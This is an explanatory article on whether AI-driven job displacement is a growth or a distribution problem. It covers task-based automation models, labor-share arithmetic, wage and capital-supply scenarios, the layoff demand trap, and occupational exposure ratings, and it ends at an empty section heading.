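# Job Displacement from AI: A Growth Problem or a Distribution Problem?

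## What "growth problem" and "distribution problem" mean

Job displacement from artificial intelligence (AI) is the loss of jobs or job tasks to AI systems. Earlier machines mainly displaced weavers, farm hands and factory workers. Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write, calculate, program and analyze documents, so they compete with knowledge workers, meaning people in management, professional, sales and office jobs.

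Economists disagree about how many of these people will lose work and about what the harm would be. The second disagreement matters more for policy. Some fear that AI will replace workers without adding much output, leaving little to make up for the lost jobs. They see displacement as a growth problem and faster growth as the remedy. Others expect AI to add more than enough output to compensate everyone, but fear that most of it will go to a few people. They see displacement as a distribution problem that has to be remedied by changing who receives the output, for example through government transfers of money from some people to others. A third group expects growth and new kinds of work to spread the gains without special measures.

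### Tasks, automation and displacement

Economists who study automation usually look at tasks first and then at jobs. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) uses the example of making a shirt, which involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing and sewing, as well as accounting, marketing and sales. Either people or capital (machines and software) can do each of these tasks. Automation lets capital take over a task that people did before. Augmentation leaves the task with a person, who does it faster or better with the machine's help. Augmentation can still lead to job loss. If software lets each lawyer draft twice as many contracts and clients want no more contracts than before, the firm needs fewer lawyers.

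Automation can both reduce and increase demand for labor. Machines take over tasks that workers used to do, which is the displacement effect. Production also becomes cheaper, so output grows and firms need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do, which is the productivity effect. Technology can also create new tasks, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting demand for workers the reinstatement effect. For example, according to *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, an NBER digest of their research, the internet probably cut demand for corporate librarians but created work for web page designers and search engine optimizers.

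The gains for labor do not necessarily outweigh the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo point to technologies that are only slightly better than the workers they replace, especially where those workers' wages were already low. Economists call this so-so automation. Workers lose tasks, but firms save little and produce hardly any extra output that would raise demand for other workers.

### Labor income is output times the labor share

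The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. The rest is the capital share, which Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) describes as corporate profits, dividends, rents and interest. This two-way split is a simplification. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, points out that some income goes to neither workers nor owners of capital, such as the deposit insurance premiums that banks pay.

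The US labor share was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Other measures give different levels, because this series leaves out farms, government, nonprofits and households, and the Bureau has to estimate what the self-employed pay themselves. The direction of change is easier to interpret. According to econjared's newsletter post *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the share falls when productivity, meaning output per hour of work, grows faster than pay after inflation. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity rose 2.4 percent and real hourly pay rose 0.7 percent.

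A falling share does not by itself make workers poorer, for a reason that is pure arithmetic:

labor income = GDP × labor share

The economist Alex Tabarrok builds on this identity in his Marginal Revolution blog post *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). Using the identity requires a baseline, usually the no-AI path, which is the course output or wages would have taken without AI. The invented figures below start from an economy with an output of 100, of which workers receive 60.

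| Course of the economy | Output | Labor share | Labor income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| No-AI path: ten years at 2% growth | 122 | 60% | 73 |
| AI, strong growth, smaller fall in share | 150 | 50% | 75 |
| AI, strong growth, larger fall in share | 150 | 45% | 68 |
| AI, weak growth, larger fall in share | 125 | 45% | 56 |

With output at 150 and a labor share of 50 percent, workers as a group earn more than they would have without AI, although their share has dropped by ten points. With a 45 percent share, they earn more than today but less than they would have without AI, so whether AI has hurt them depends on the baseline. They fall below the no-AI path once their share drops below about 49 percent. If output reaches only 125 and their share is 45 percent, they earn less than today even though the economy has grown by a quarter. Tabarrok runs this kind of calculation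 on several forecasts and concludes that the transfers needed would be modest.

The identity has limits. Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, so every statement about its effect on workers' income depends on an estimate of that path. Labor income is pay times the amount of work, so it can fall through lower wages, fewer jobs or both. Less work doesn't have to mean unemployment, either. Tabarrok told Lichtenberg (2026), of *Fortune*, that people hear "less work" and think of unemployment, when it could also mean a shorter week, a longer retirement or more holidays.

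Output and the labor share also affect each other. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) studies a competitive economy in which doubling all inputs doubles output. Autor and Kausik prove that the labor share that maximizes the average wage depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is above that level, more automation lowers the share but raises the average wage, because output per worker grows by more than the share shrinks. They estimate that the United States and eleven other rich countries are all above that level, and that the falling share accounted for about 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their result assumes that technology drives the fall. If firms push the share down through market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. The American data also come from decades in which the share fell slowly, so they are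 a weak guide to what would happen if it collapsed.

AI is a complement to labor if more AI raises the share of income going to workers, and a substitute if it lowers that share. A substitute in this sense can still raise wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) calculates AI's effect on the wage as the rise in output per worker minus the fall in the labor share. In its main case, income shifts toward capital but the wage still rises, which the paper calls complementarity in a looser sense of the word. In the extreme case, where a unit of AI does exactly what some number of workers do, the wage falls.

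### Three claims that people run together

The growth problem comes in several versions. The simplest is so-so automation on a large scale. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, gives a simplified example in which four self-checkout kiosks and one supervisor replace four cashiers. Output per worker rises, but the shop creates too little new work for the people it let go. Evidence on whether real kiosks have reduced retail employment is mixed. Another version concerns capital. *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg 2026) describes AI investment competing for funds while higher long-term interest rates hold back homebuilding. Much of the equipment is also imported, and an imported server adds nothing to GDP on arrival because it is added as investment and subtracted as an import.

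Of the versions of the growth problem, lost spending fits the label worst. In the model of *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a firm that automates saves on wages and expects to win sales from its rivals, but automation also reduces the demand they all depend on. Since every firm does the same, the gains in market share cancel out, and firms automate more than is efficient. Better AI makes this worse because it strengthens each firm's incentive to try to outcompete its rivals by automating. The paper's argument is not that better AI lowers welfare overall, but if the model is right, more capable AI will not cure this shortage of demand.

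For the distribution problem in its pure form, the place to look is Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*. Korinek assumes full automation, a state in which machines can do all economically valuable work, and writes output as

Y = A · F(K, L + M)

where A is technology, K is ordinary capital, L is labor and M is machines that can do whatever people do. Labor and machines enter as a simple sum, so a worker is worth exactly what an equivalent machine is worth. People can build machines without limit. As they do, output grows faster and the wage declines. Korinek's remedy follows from the same equation: with output rising so quickly, "a small sliver" of it would be enough to compensate workers. Whether governments would hand it over is a political question, and Korinek expects it to be a hard one.

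People who think the gains will spread by themselves expect this to happen through new tasks and the extra spending that cheaper production allows. They can point to the 1990s, when, as Roytburg recounts, the few companies that invested early reaped the capital gains, but the productivity growth from cheaper software soon spread through the economy and wages followed. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says large firms capture the gains first in almost every technological revolution. There is no guarantee that AI's gains will spread as quickly as those of the 1990s.

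The record-low labor share does not prove that there is a distribution problem, though it is often offered as proof. The share can fall while workers gain, and Daco says the productivity gains behind the recent fall largely predate the AI boom. Output has not boomed either. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, but it has grown by only 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, close to the long-run average of 2.2 percent. Establishing a distribution problem would require showing that output is well above what it would have been without AI, and that most people's incomes are below what they would have been.

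### Who gets what: three layers of distribution

"Distribution" can mean the division of income between labor and capital, which the labor share measures, or the division among workers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which some workers complement AI and others compete with it. As AI improves, pay rises for the complementary workers, whom firms need both to use AI and to build it. Pay falls for the workers who compete with AI, even though some of them also help build it. Total labor income can still stay on the path it would have followed without AI.

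The people who lose from AI are not necessarily those whose work it can do best. Economists call the share of an occupation's work that AI can do, or is doing, its exposure, which is not a forecast of job loss. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* summarizes a study by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, which found that many highly exposed American workers are well placed to adapt. About 7.2 million are both highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs.

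Distribution also concerns the division between people who own capital and people who do not. Autor and Kausik, whose results are otherwise favorable for wages, say that a falling labor share necessarily widens inequality because capital ownership is so uneven. They contrast Norway, which invests its oil profits in a public fund, with mineral-rich states where a few people control the wealth. But not all of the capital share goes to the rich. National accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would earn by letting their own homes, and ITIF notes that rental income rose 92 percent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose 68 percent.

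A policy that works on one layer can leave another unchanged. For example, a payroll tax cut raises the income of labor as a group but gives nothing to someone who has lost a job and cannot find another.

### Who holds which view

Tawil sorts the public debate by how soon AI will do many work tasks reliably and by how strong and fast job creation will be.

| Camp | AI does many tasks reliably | Job creation | Main names |
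|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | Within 5 to 10 years | Weak | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sam Altman (OpenAI), Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft AI), Anton Korinek |
| Patient | In more than 10 years | Moderate | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor, Daron Acemoglu |
| Excited | Opinions differ | Strong | Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan; David Autor, conditionally |

People who are alarmed about AI think it will soon do most of the tasks in most white-collar professions, and that employers will then lay people off and too few new jobs will appear. Amodei's warnings about entry-level office work are the best-known version of this view. AI has improved in a few years, whereas earlier technologies usually took decades to mature. It also threatens junior staff in many fields at once rather than in particular trades, which leaves them with fewer other jobs to move to.

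Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal technology" and expect its effects to take decades. People who expect slow change point to limits on what AI systems can do, how reliably they do it, and how fast organizations can adopt them. Better models do not necessarily lead to faster adoption. For example, factories had to be redesigned to make the most of electricity, which took more than forty years.

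The optimists fall into two groups. Venture capitalists Andreessen and Tan trust the market, and Andreessen writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will". Autor thinks AI could restore middle-class work if institutions steer it that way, but he doesn't forecast that this will happen. Both arguments depend on demand growing as prices fall. That seems likely in health care, but in farming productivity grew faster than demand and employment collapsed.

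Tawil's questions are about jobs, so the camps match the claims about growth and distribution only loosely. Korinek is alarmed and sees a distribution problem. Acemoglu, who doubts that generative AI will soon bring extraordinary productivity gains, is the patient economist closest to seeing a growth problem, while Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the speed of the change more than its eventual size. Autor is in the excited camp on jobs, but he and Kausik warn that wages could rise while ownership becomes concentrated enough to endanger democratic government. The camps could also be right at different times. Slow adoption may prove the patient camp right for some years, until a breakthrough removes the obstacles and what the alarmed fear, or what the excited hope for, suddenly happens.

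## Economic models of automation, wages and output

Workers' income is GDP multiplied by the labor share, but this doesn't explain why AI would raise GDP or lower the labor share. To explain those effects, economists who study automation mostly use the task model, which derives growth, wages and the labor share from a few quantities that researchers can at least try to measure. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, adapts the model to AI and compares three scenarios for 2030. The middle scenario serves well as a worked example.

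### Output as a bundle of tasks

In the model, the economy produces goods and services by completing a very large number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Each performance of a task, for example one contract review, is called an instance. Either a worker or capital can do it, and the firm chooses whichever is cheaper. If a lawyer costs $100 an hour and needs two hours for a review, the firm will use software that does it for $120. If lawyers' pay fell to $50 an hour, the firm would use the lawyer instead, so wages affect how much firms automate.

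Tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Cheap contract review, for example, is of little use without someone to negotiate the contract. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Korinek and colleagues set at 0.5. At that value, when one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the rest, the economy uses only about 5 percent more of it. That task's share of total spending therefore shrinks, and the share going to slow, expensive human tasks grows. This protects workers only if the elasticity is below one, and published estimates fall on both sides of one. If it is above one, the cheap machine tasks would take a growing share of spending instead.

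The scenarios include all three effects that Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish. Displacement moves a task's entire wage bill to capital, whether the machine saves 1 percent or 50 percent. The productivity effect comes from that saving. In the middle scenario, AI automates three quarters of the instances it performs and helps a worker with the rest. Reinstatement is weak, with one new task for every four that AI automates, which is a cautious assumption by historical standards. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that new tasks in the United States roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but amounted to about half of them between 1987 and 2017.

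When AI helps lawyers draft faster, contracts become cheaper and more clients buy them. At an elasticity of 0.5, however, the extra work uses up only half of the saved hours. The remaining labor moves to occupations that AI doesn't affect, such as construction, where demand grows as the economy gets richer.

### Hulten's theorem and the size of the gain

A 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten can be used to estimate how much automation adds to output. In an efficient economy, a cost saving on one task raises the productivity of the whole economy by the percentage saved times that task's share of total spending. If contract review accounts for 1 percent of all spending and becomes 20 percent cheaper, total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) rises by about 0.2 percent. The total gain is the sum of these products over all tasks, and calculating it doesn't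 require knowing how the tasks fit together.

For AI, the sum comes down to four numbers:

productivity gain ≈ labor share × m × d × a

Here m is the fraction of people's tasks that AI affects, d is the fraction of instances of those tasks in which people use it, and a is the cost saving per instance in natural logarithms. A saving of 0.45 in logs means the cost falls by about 36 percent. The formula includes the labor share because m counts only the tasks that people did before AI, which account for 60 percent of spending.

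In the middle scenario AI affects 30 percent of tasks at the start of 2030, firms use it on 40 percent of their instances, and it saves 0.45 on each:

0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

That is about 3 percent more output from the same labor and capital. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. As AI makes its tasks cheaper, they take up a smaller share of total spending and further savings on them add less to output, so the exact solution is slightly lower, at 0.029. GDP rises by much more, 8.3 percent, because automated tasks need computers and data centers, so the capital stock grows by 13.8 percent.

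In this calculation, a saving of a given size adds the same amount to productivity whether AI replaces a lawyer or assists her. Lawyers can therefore fare very differently in two economies with identical productivity gains.

The sum also leaves out discovery, since it counts only cheaper ways of doing existing work. Korinek and colleagues add a research sector whose budget is a share of GDP, so a richer economy finds more ideas. The effect by 2030 is small because a GDP gain of 5 percent raises annual productivity growth from 1.00 to at most 1.05 percent, and new ideas take decades to accumulate. They say this estimate is probably a lower bound, because their model omits some ways automated research could speed up further automation.

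### Acemoglu's estimate and its inputs

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect comes from the same kind of sum. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving, and concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. The gain in GDP, which includes extra investment, would be 1.1 to 1.6 percent, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

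Acemoglu's inputs date from the first wave of chatbot research. AI appeared able to affect about a fifth of tasks, by value. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find only 23 percent of those worth automating within ten years, a figure from a study of computer vision. That left 4.6 percent of all tasks, on which labor costs would fall by about 27 percent, the average from early trials.

Later data exceed the 4.6 percent figure. By late 2025, tasks that make up about 14 percent of American working time already saw significant use of Claude. Korinek and colleagues consider this measure conservative because it counts assistance at half weight and excludes tasks with little use. But they estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for only 10 percent of the instances of those tasks, so AI performed about 1.4 percent of all instances. Even so, applying Hulten's formula to their mid-2026 figures gives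 a productivity gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent, around half of what Acemoglu allowed for the whole decade.

The assumed cost saving of 27 percent has held up better. It equals 0.31 in logs, within the 0.30 to 0.45 range that Korinek and colleagues use to start their scenarios, based on field trials and firms at the frontier.

The 0.66 percent estimate no longer looks like a ceiling, but the method is sound. Most of the gap between it and the 3 percent in the worked example comes from assuming that AI does 12 percent of instances instead of 4.6 percent. The productivity figures don't settle Acemoglu's separate doubt about reinstatement, the creation of new tasks for people. He asks, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?"

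### How wages and capital split the gain

Competitive firms pay out everything they earn, either as wages or as payment for the use of capital. The price of using capital for a year is its rental price, which covers both the owner's return and wear. A productivity gain has to show up as a higher wage, a higher rental price, or some of each:

labor share × rise in wage + capital share × rise in rental price ≈ productivity gain

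Solving for the wage gives

rise in wage ≈ m × d × a − (capital share ÷ labor share) × rise in rental price

with every rise in logs and relative to the no-AI path. The first term is the average cost saving across the work that people did before AI. The second is what workers lose because capital has become more expensive. With shares of 40 and 60 percent, each 1 percent on the rental price takes two thirds of a percent off the wage.

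Displacement doesn't appear in the formula. It affects the average wage only through the rental price of capital. As AI takes over more tasks, firms need more capital and bid up its price.

The increase in the rental price of capital depends on the elasticity of capital supply, the percentage by which the capital stock grows when the rental price rises by 1 percent. If investors supply any amount of capital at an unchanged return, the second term is zero and the wage rises by the full 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.054, or about 5.5 percent. Korinek and colleagues assume an elasticity of 3. The rental price then rises by 4.6 percent, and the approximate formula gives a wage increase of about 2.4 percent. Using the exact productivity gain of 0.029 lowers this to 1.9 percent, so the limited supply of capital removes about two thirds of the wage gain.

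The elasticity of 3 is a judgment. It is half the roughly 6 used in an earlier model of long-run saving, and much of the evidence points to less than 6. Five years of saving at historical rates would give less than 3. Korinek and colleagues lean toward the high side for the short run because investors finance computing equipment on a world market and builders can install it in a year or two. Their reruns of the middle scenario show how much the results depend on this choice. The rerun figures differ slightly from the simple calculation because they include the time displaced workers need to find new jobs.

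| Elasticity of capital supply | GDP, against no-AI path | Average wage, against no-AI path | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | 55.1% |
| 3 | +8.3% | +2.1% | 56.1% |
| 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | 56.5% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | 57.0% |

AI is equally capable in all four rows, and GDP is well above the no-AI path in each. Only the average wage changes sign.

### When the average wage can fall

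The bottom row illustrates a general result. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot Arithmetic*, showed that new technology raises the average wage if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods, as the data indicate they have. The result assumes perfectly elastic capital, meaning that investors supply any amount of it at a fixed return. Competition makes firms sell at cost, so when technology lowers the cost of production, somebody's real income has to rise. Because the return to investors is fixed, the gain must go to workers. The condition about investment goods is needed because more expensive machines would have a higher rental price even at the same rate of return.

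This theorem is reassuring about the average worker in the long run, but it doesn't establish how long the long run is. In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) built a model in which only capitalists and skilled workers save, so capital accumulates slowly. In their main case, real wages fall at first and eventually recover, but the recovery can take generations.

In the short run the average wage can fall if capital is scarce and the savings from automation are small, which is the case of so-so automation. Korinek and colleagues derive the elasticity of capital supply above which AI raises the average wage:

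threshold ≈ (1 ÷ labor share) × [capital share − σ + ψ × ((1 − ρ) ÷ a − (1 − σ))]

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, ψ is the share of AI's work that is automation, and ρ is the number of new tasks per automated task. The division by a is important because it means that a smaller saving per task raises the threshold. Firms need nearly as much capital to automate the task but gain less by doing so.

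In the worked example, the threshold is about 1.3, well below the assumed elasticity of 3. If AI cut the cost of each instance by only 18 percent (0.20 in logs) and everything else stayed the same, the threshold would rise to 3.9. Productivity would still grow by about 1.4 percent, but the average wage would end up roughly half a percent below the no-AI path. Korinek and colleagues also report a harsher case that keeps the full saving of 0.45 but assumes that AI automates 90 percent of what it affects, no new tasks appear, displaced workers take longer to find jobs and the capital elasticity is 1. In that case, GDP is 7.2 percent above its no-AI path, while total labor income is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP.

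Acemoglu gives conditions under which cheap, plentiful capital, the apparent remedy in these cases, lowers wages at first. Korinek and colleagues assume that technology determines which tasks firms can automate. If firms can choose which tasks to automate, more capital makes it worthwhile to automate more of them, and the extra displacement can outweigh the benefit of working with more equipment. In Acemoglu's growth model, wages rise alongside capital accumulation in the long run, but a higher saving rate first lowers the wage and then slows its growth.

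Hulten's sum can also go wrong when firms pay some workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but would produce and earn $20 in their next-best job. A machine that does the work for $25 an hour saves the firm $5. But the economy is $5 poorer, because it has spent $25 on equipment to free a worker who now adds only $20. *Firms often use automation to control certain workers' wages* (Dizikes, 2026) reports research finding that American firms since 1980 have often automated the work of people with such a wage premium instead of looking for the largest productivity gains. This is a growth problem because each firm profits from a change that adds little to output or reduces it.

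### A falling labor share with a rising wage

The labor share falls in every row of the table above, and the average wage rises in three of them. Autor and Kausik also showed in 2026 that the average wage can rise while the labor share falls. They did so without the task model, by proving that a labor share above a certain level holds the average wage down.

In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labor share, say from 60 to 59.4 percent of income, is estimated to raise the average wage by 2.4 percent. In the other eleven countries as a group, the labor share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and wages are estimated to have grown about 6 percent less as a result.

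The theorem is more reliable than these numbers. The formula for the wage effect uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, measured in dollars or euros. If capital were measured in thousands of dollars, the logarithm would be negative, and the same fitted curve would suggest that a falling labor share lowers wages. A result that changes with the unit of measurement can't show that the labor share is too high. The task model is a better guide here because the size of the cost saving, which trials can measure, determines how much output automation adds.

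### Why some skilled workers gain and others lose

The average wage can rise by 2 percent while some workers lose a lot, most simply because AI does some people's work and not others'. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, the pay of workers whom AI can replace falls with the price of AI, regardless of how many such workers there are, so training some of them for other work would not raise the pay of those who stay. The pay of doctors, teachers and managers, who in this model use AI but don't compete with it, rises in line with GDP.

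Most office jobs don't fit neatly into either group, because AI can do part of the work in almost all of them. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect on pay depends on which part. They assume that a worker must be able to do every task in a job that machines haven't taken over, and that someone with more expertise can do all the tasks of someone with less, but not the reverse. Automating the easy tasks therefore leaves a harder job that fewer people can do, and it pays more. If the hard tasks are automated instead, more people can do the job and its pay falls.

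Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could take over. Software took over basic bookkeeping and left accounting clerks with the problems that needed judgment. Between 1980 and 2018, their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the record-keeping and price calculations that had been the skilled part of their job, and kept the counting and stocking. Over the same period, their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

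Autor and Thompson measured how the expertise required in 303 occupations changed between 1977 and 2018. They compared official job descriptions from the two years to find which tasks had disappeared or appeared, and scored each task's expertise by its vocabulary, on the principle that specialists use rare words that belong to one field. Their essay *Beyond Job Displacement* reports that pay rose by 18 percent where an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, while employment fell as expertise rose. Employment also fell in occupations that lost tasks, but their wages didn't.

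They acknowledge another possible explanation for the pattern. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because productive clerks met all the demand for bookkeeping, not because fewer people qualified. The data also cover ordinary computers, which followed rules that programmers wrote. AI learns from examples and can do tasks that nobody knows how to spell out, so it may take over more of the expert part of a job.

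The same task can be expert work in one job and a chore in another. Basic coding is a supporting task for a senior software engineer but most of what a junior developer knows how to do. AI that writes basic code should therefore raise the senior's pay and lower the junior's, even though both are "exposed" to the same degree. The model leaves out the effect on training. Senior engineers start as juniors, so if junior work no longer pays enough to attract people, the economy may eventually run short of senior workers.

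Average pay in an occupation can also mislead, because it leaves out the workers who moved to other occupations. McKay (2026), in *How much of your job will AI take over?*, a Minneapolis Fed article, reports that wages rise on average in occupations with automated tasks, while some workers switch occupations. Those who switch may have done worse.

Pay can fall without a machine taking over any task. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, study technology that standardizes work so that it matters less who does it. They write the output of a job as

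output = z^s × ω^(1−s)

where z is the quality of the firm's system, ω is how good the worker is at that particular job, and s is the share of tasks that the firm has standardized. At s = 0 everything depends on the worker. At s = 1 anyone will do. The firm can then fill a vacancy easily, so it has less reason to pay well to keep people. Productivity rises and pay can fall, even though the job still exists. Their examples include call-center staff who read answers from a screen and warehouse workers who follow spoken instructions, which in one account cut training from two or three weeks to two or three days.

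The result depends on employers having power over wages and on firms differing from one another. If all firms are alike, easier hiring helps workers find jobs as much as it helps firms find workers, and labor's share of total output need not fall. Fukui and colleagues wrote the model to explain low pay in services over recent decades, so applying it to AI assistants is an extrapolation.

Althoff and Reichardt (2026) also study simplification and find that it helps workers. In their model, people choose occupations that suit their skills and learn on the job, and AI makes some tasks easier. This simplification is the main reason AI narrows wage inequality in the model, and average wages rise whether progress is slow or rapid. When more people can do a job, one side of the debate expects less skilled workers to move into it, while the other expects employers to pay less for it. A chatbot that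 lets a novice handle insurance claims could have both effects, and which is larger would depend on how many employers compete for claims staff.

### Could layoffs shrink demand?

All the models discussed so far assume that the economy sells whatever it can produce. Korinek and colleagues state that theirs leaves out the loop in which layoffs cut spending and lower spending leads to more layoffs. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas build a model around the effect of layoffs on spending.

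In their example, a worker costs $100 and an AI system does the same work for $30, so the firm saves $70 by automating. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost pay from a new job or benefits and is $70 short. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that made the layoff loses only $3.50 of those sales and its rivals lose the rest. The firm's net saving is therefore $66.50, while the industry's is only $35. With a very large number of firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for all of them together. A monopolist would automate the amount that is best for the industry, because it would bear the whole loss of sales.

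In Falk and Tsoukalas's basic model, the trap reduces wage income and profits but not output. Each firm produces the same amount whether people or AI do the work, and when spending falls, the price drops until everything sells. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. Falk and Tsoukalas still find too much automation when they relax that assumption, let wages adjust and allow new firms to enter. Their result supports taxing automation but doesn't predict a slump.

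The usual reply to the fear of a slump is that other spending can make up for what displaced workers no longer spend. Automation lowers costs, and where competition pushes firms to pass on the savings, customers who still have jobs can buy more of other things. Owners spend some of their extra profits and invest some of the rest, for example in data centers, which creates sales for other firms. If spending still falls short, the central bank can cut interest rates and the government can cut taxes or pay more in benefits. ITIF's *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026) treats displacement as temporary pain, comparing it to sore muscles after exercise.

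These replies give stronger reasons to expect that demand will recover than that it will recover quickly. Prices may take time to fall, and owners of capital spend less of an extra dollar than workers do. Central banks can cut interest rates only so far, and lower rates do little for a laid-off claims handler who has no income to borrow against. A sharp wave of layoffs could cause a recession even while the economy's capacity to produce is growing.

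The argument also depends on workers' total income falling, or at least falling behind output, and displacement alone doesn't guarantee that. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labor income in 2030 is 1.4 percent above the no-AI path, so workers as a group have no less to spend. In their harsher case, with capital scarce and no new tasks, labor income is lower by 4.3 percent of GDP and owners' income is higher by about 11.5 percent of GDP. If workers spend all they earn, owners would have to spend or invest more than a third of their gain to keep total sales at the no-AI level, and all of it to buy everything the economy could produce.

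## Ratings and trials of AI on skilled office work

The task model forecasts wages and output from a few numbers, including the share of tasks that AI affects and the saving on each task. The share comes mainly from exposure ratings and the saving mainly from trials. Neither ratings nor trials measure job losses, although people often quote both as if they did.

### How researchers rate an occupation

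Most ratings start from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of about 800 occupations. For *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and colleagues had people and GPT-4 score each task. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could help a person do it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if this would also require software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. The score, known as β, describes what is possible in principle.

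Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure in 2026 that also accounts for how people actually use AI. Their "observed exposure" treats a task as covered if its β is above zero and people use Claude for it often enough at work. A covered task counts fully where Claude does it outright and half where Claude assists. An occupation's rating is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes.

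Data entry keyers, who copy information from documents into databases, are among the ten occupations most exposed to AI. The time shares and scores below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Task | Share of time | β | Use of Claude | Adds to β rating | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read documents and enter the data | 60% | 1 | Automated | 60 | 60 |
| Check entries and correct errors | 20% | 1 | Assisted | 20 | 10 |
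| Keep a log of finished work | 10% | 0.5 | Too little to count | 5 | 0 |
| File the paper originals | 10% | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | | | 85 | 70 |

Data entry keyers have an observed exposure of 67 percent, but that figure doesn't determine how many of them will lose their jobs. At the same exposure, their employers might keep a third of the staff to do the remaining tasks, keep everyone and process more documents, or find that the remaining tasks aren't enough to make up a job.

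### Why educated work scores highest

Massenkoff and McCrory compared the most exposed quarter of American workers with the 30 percent who have no observed exposure, such as cooks, lifeguards and motorcycle mechanics. The exposed group earned 47 percent more. About 17 percent of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed.

Part of the reason is that language models produce text and code, as office workers do, and can't do physical work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also suggest that AI can learn much of what formal education teaches, because most of that knowledge is written down. What experienced staff know from practice often isn't.

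Some highly exposed occupations differ from the averages. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75 percent, but customer service representatives rank second, and neither they nor data entry keyers are well paid.

### The gap between possible and actual use

β rates 94 percent of the work in computer and mathematical occupations as within reach of a language model, but use of Claude covers 33 percent. Some of the uncovered tasks are beyond current models, while others are held up by a lack of software, legal permission or a way to check the result. For example, a model could speed up authorizing drug refills, which has the full β score of 1, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of anyone using Claude for it.

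This gap is a poor measure of the displacement still to come. β measures the potential to double a person's speed, which is far short of replacing the person, and it reflects the models of early 2023, so the true ceiling is probably higher by now. The figure for actual use is also inaccurate. It covers only Claude, so it can miss tasks that people do with ChatGPT or Gemini. It can also overstate use, because a task counts as covered once enough people use Claude for it, even if most people still do it by hand. Korinek and colleagues scale coverage down to a tenth for this reason.

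Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users on how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were higher than observed exposure and lower than β, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years of experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year, and often explained that AI lacks judgment and knowledge of the situation. The respondents are enthusiasts, however, and about 30 percent of them work in computer and mathematical jobs, which employ 4 percent of Americans.

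The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of job growth through 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure, but they show no such relationship with β alone. This is weak evidence that the ratings predict employment, because the Bureau's forecasts have added little predictive value beyond extending past trends in a straight line. An earlier rating of how easily jobs could move abroad classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of those jobs were still growing healthily. So far, payroll records show no widespread loss of jobs in exposed occupations, though young workers in them have fallen behind.

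### Doing the task or helping with it

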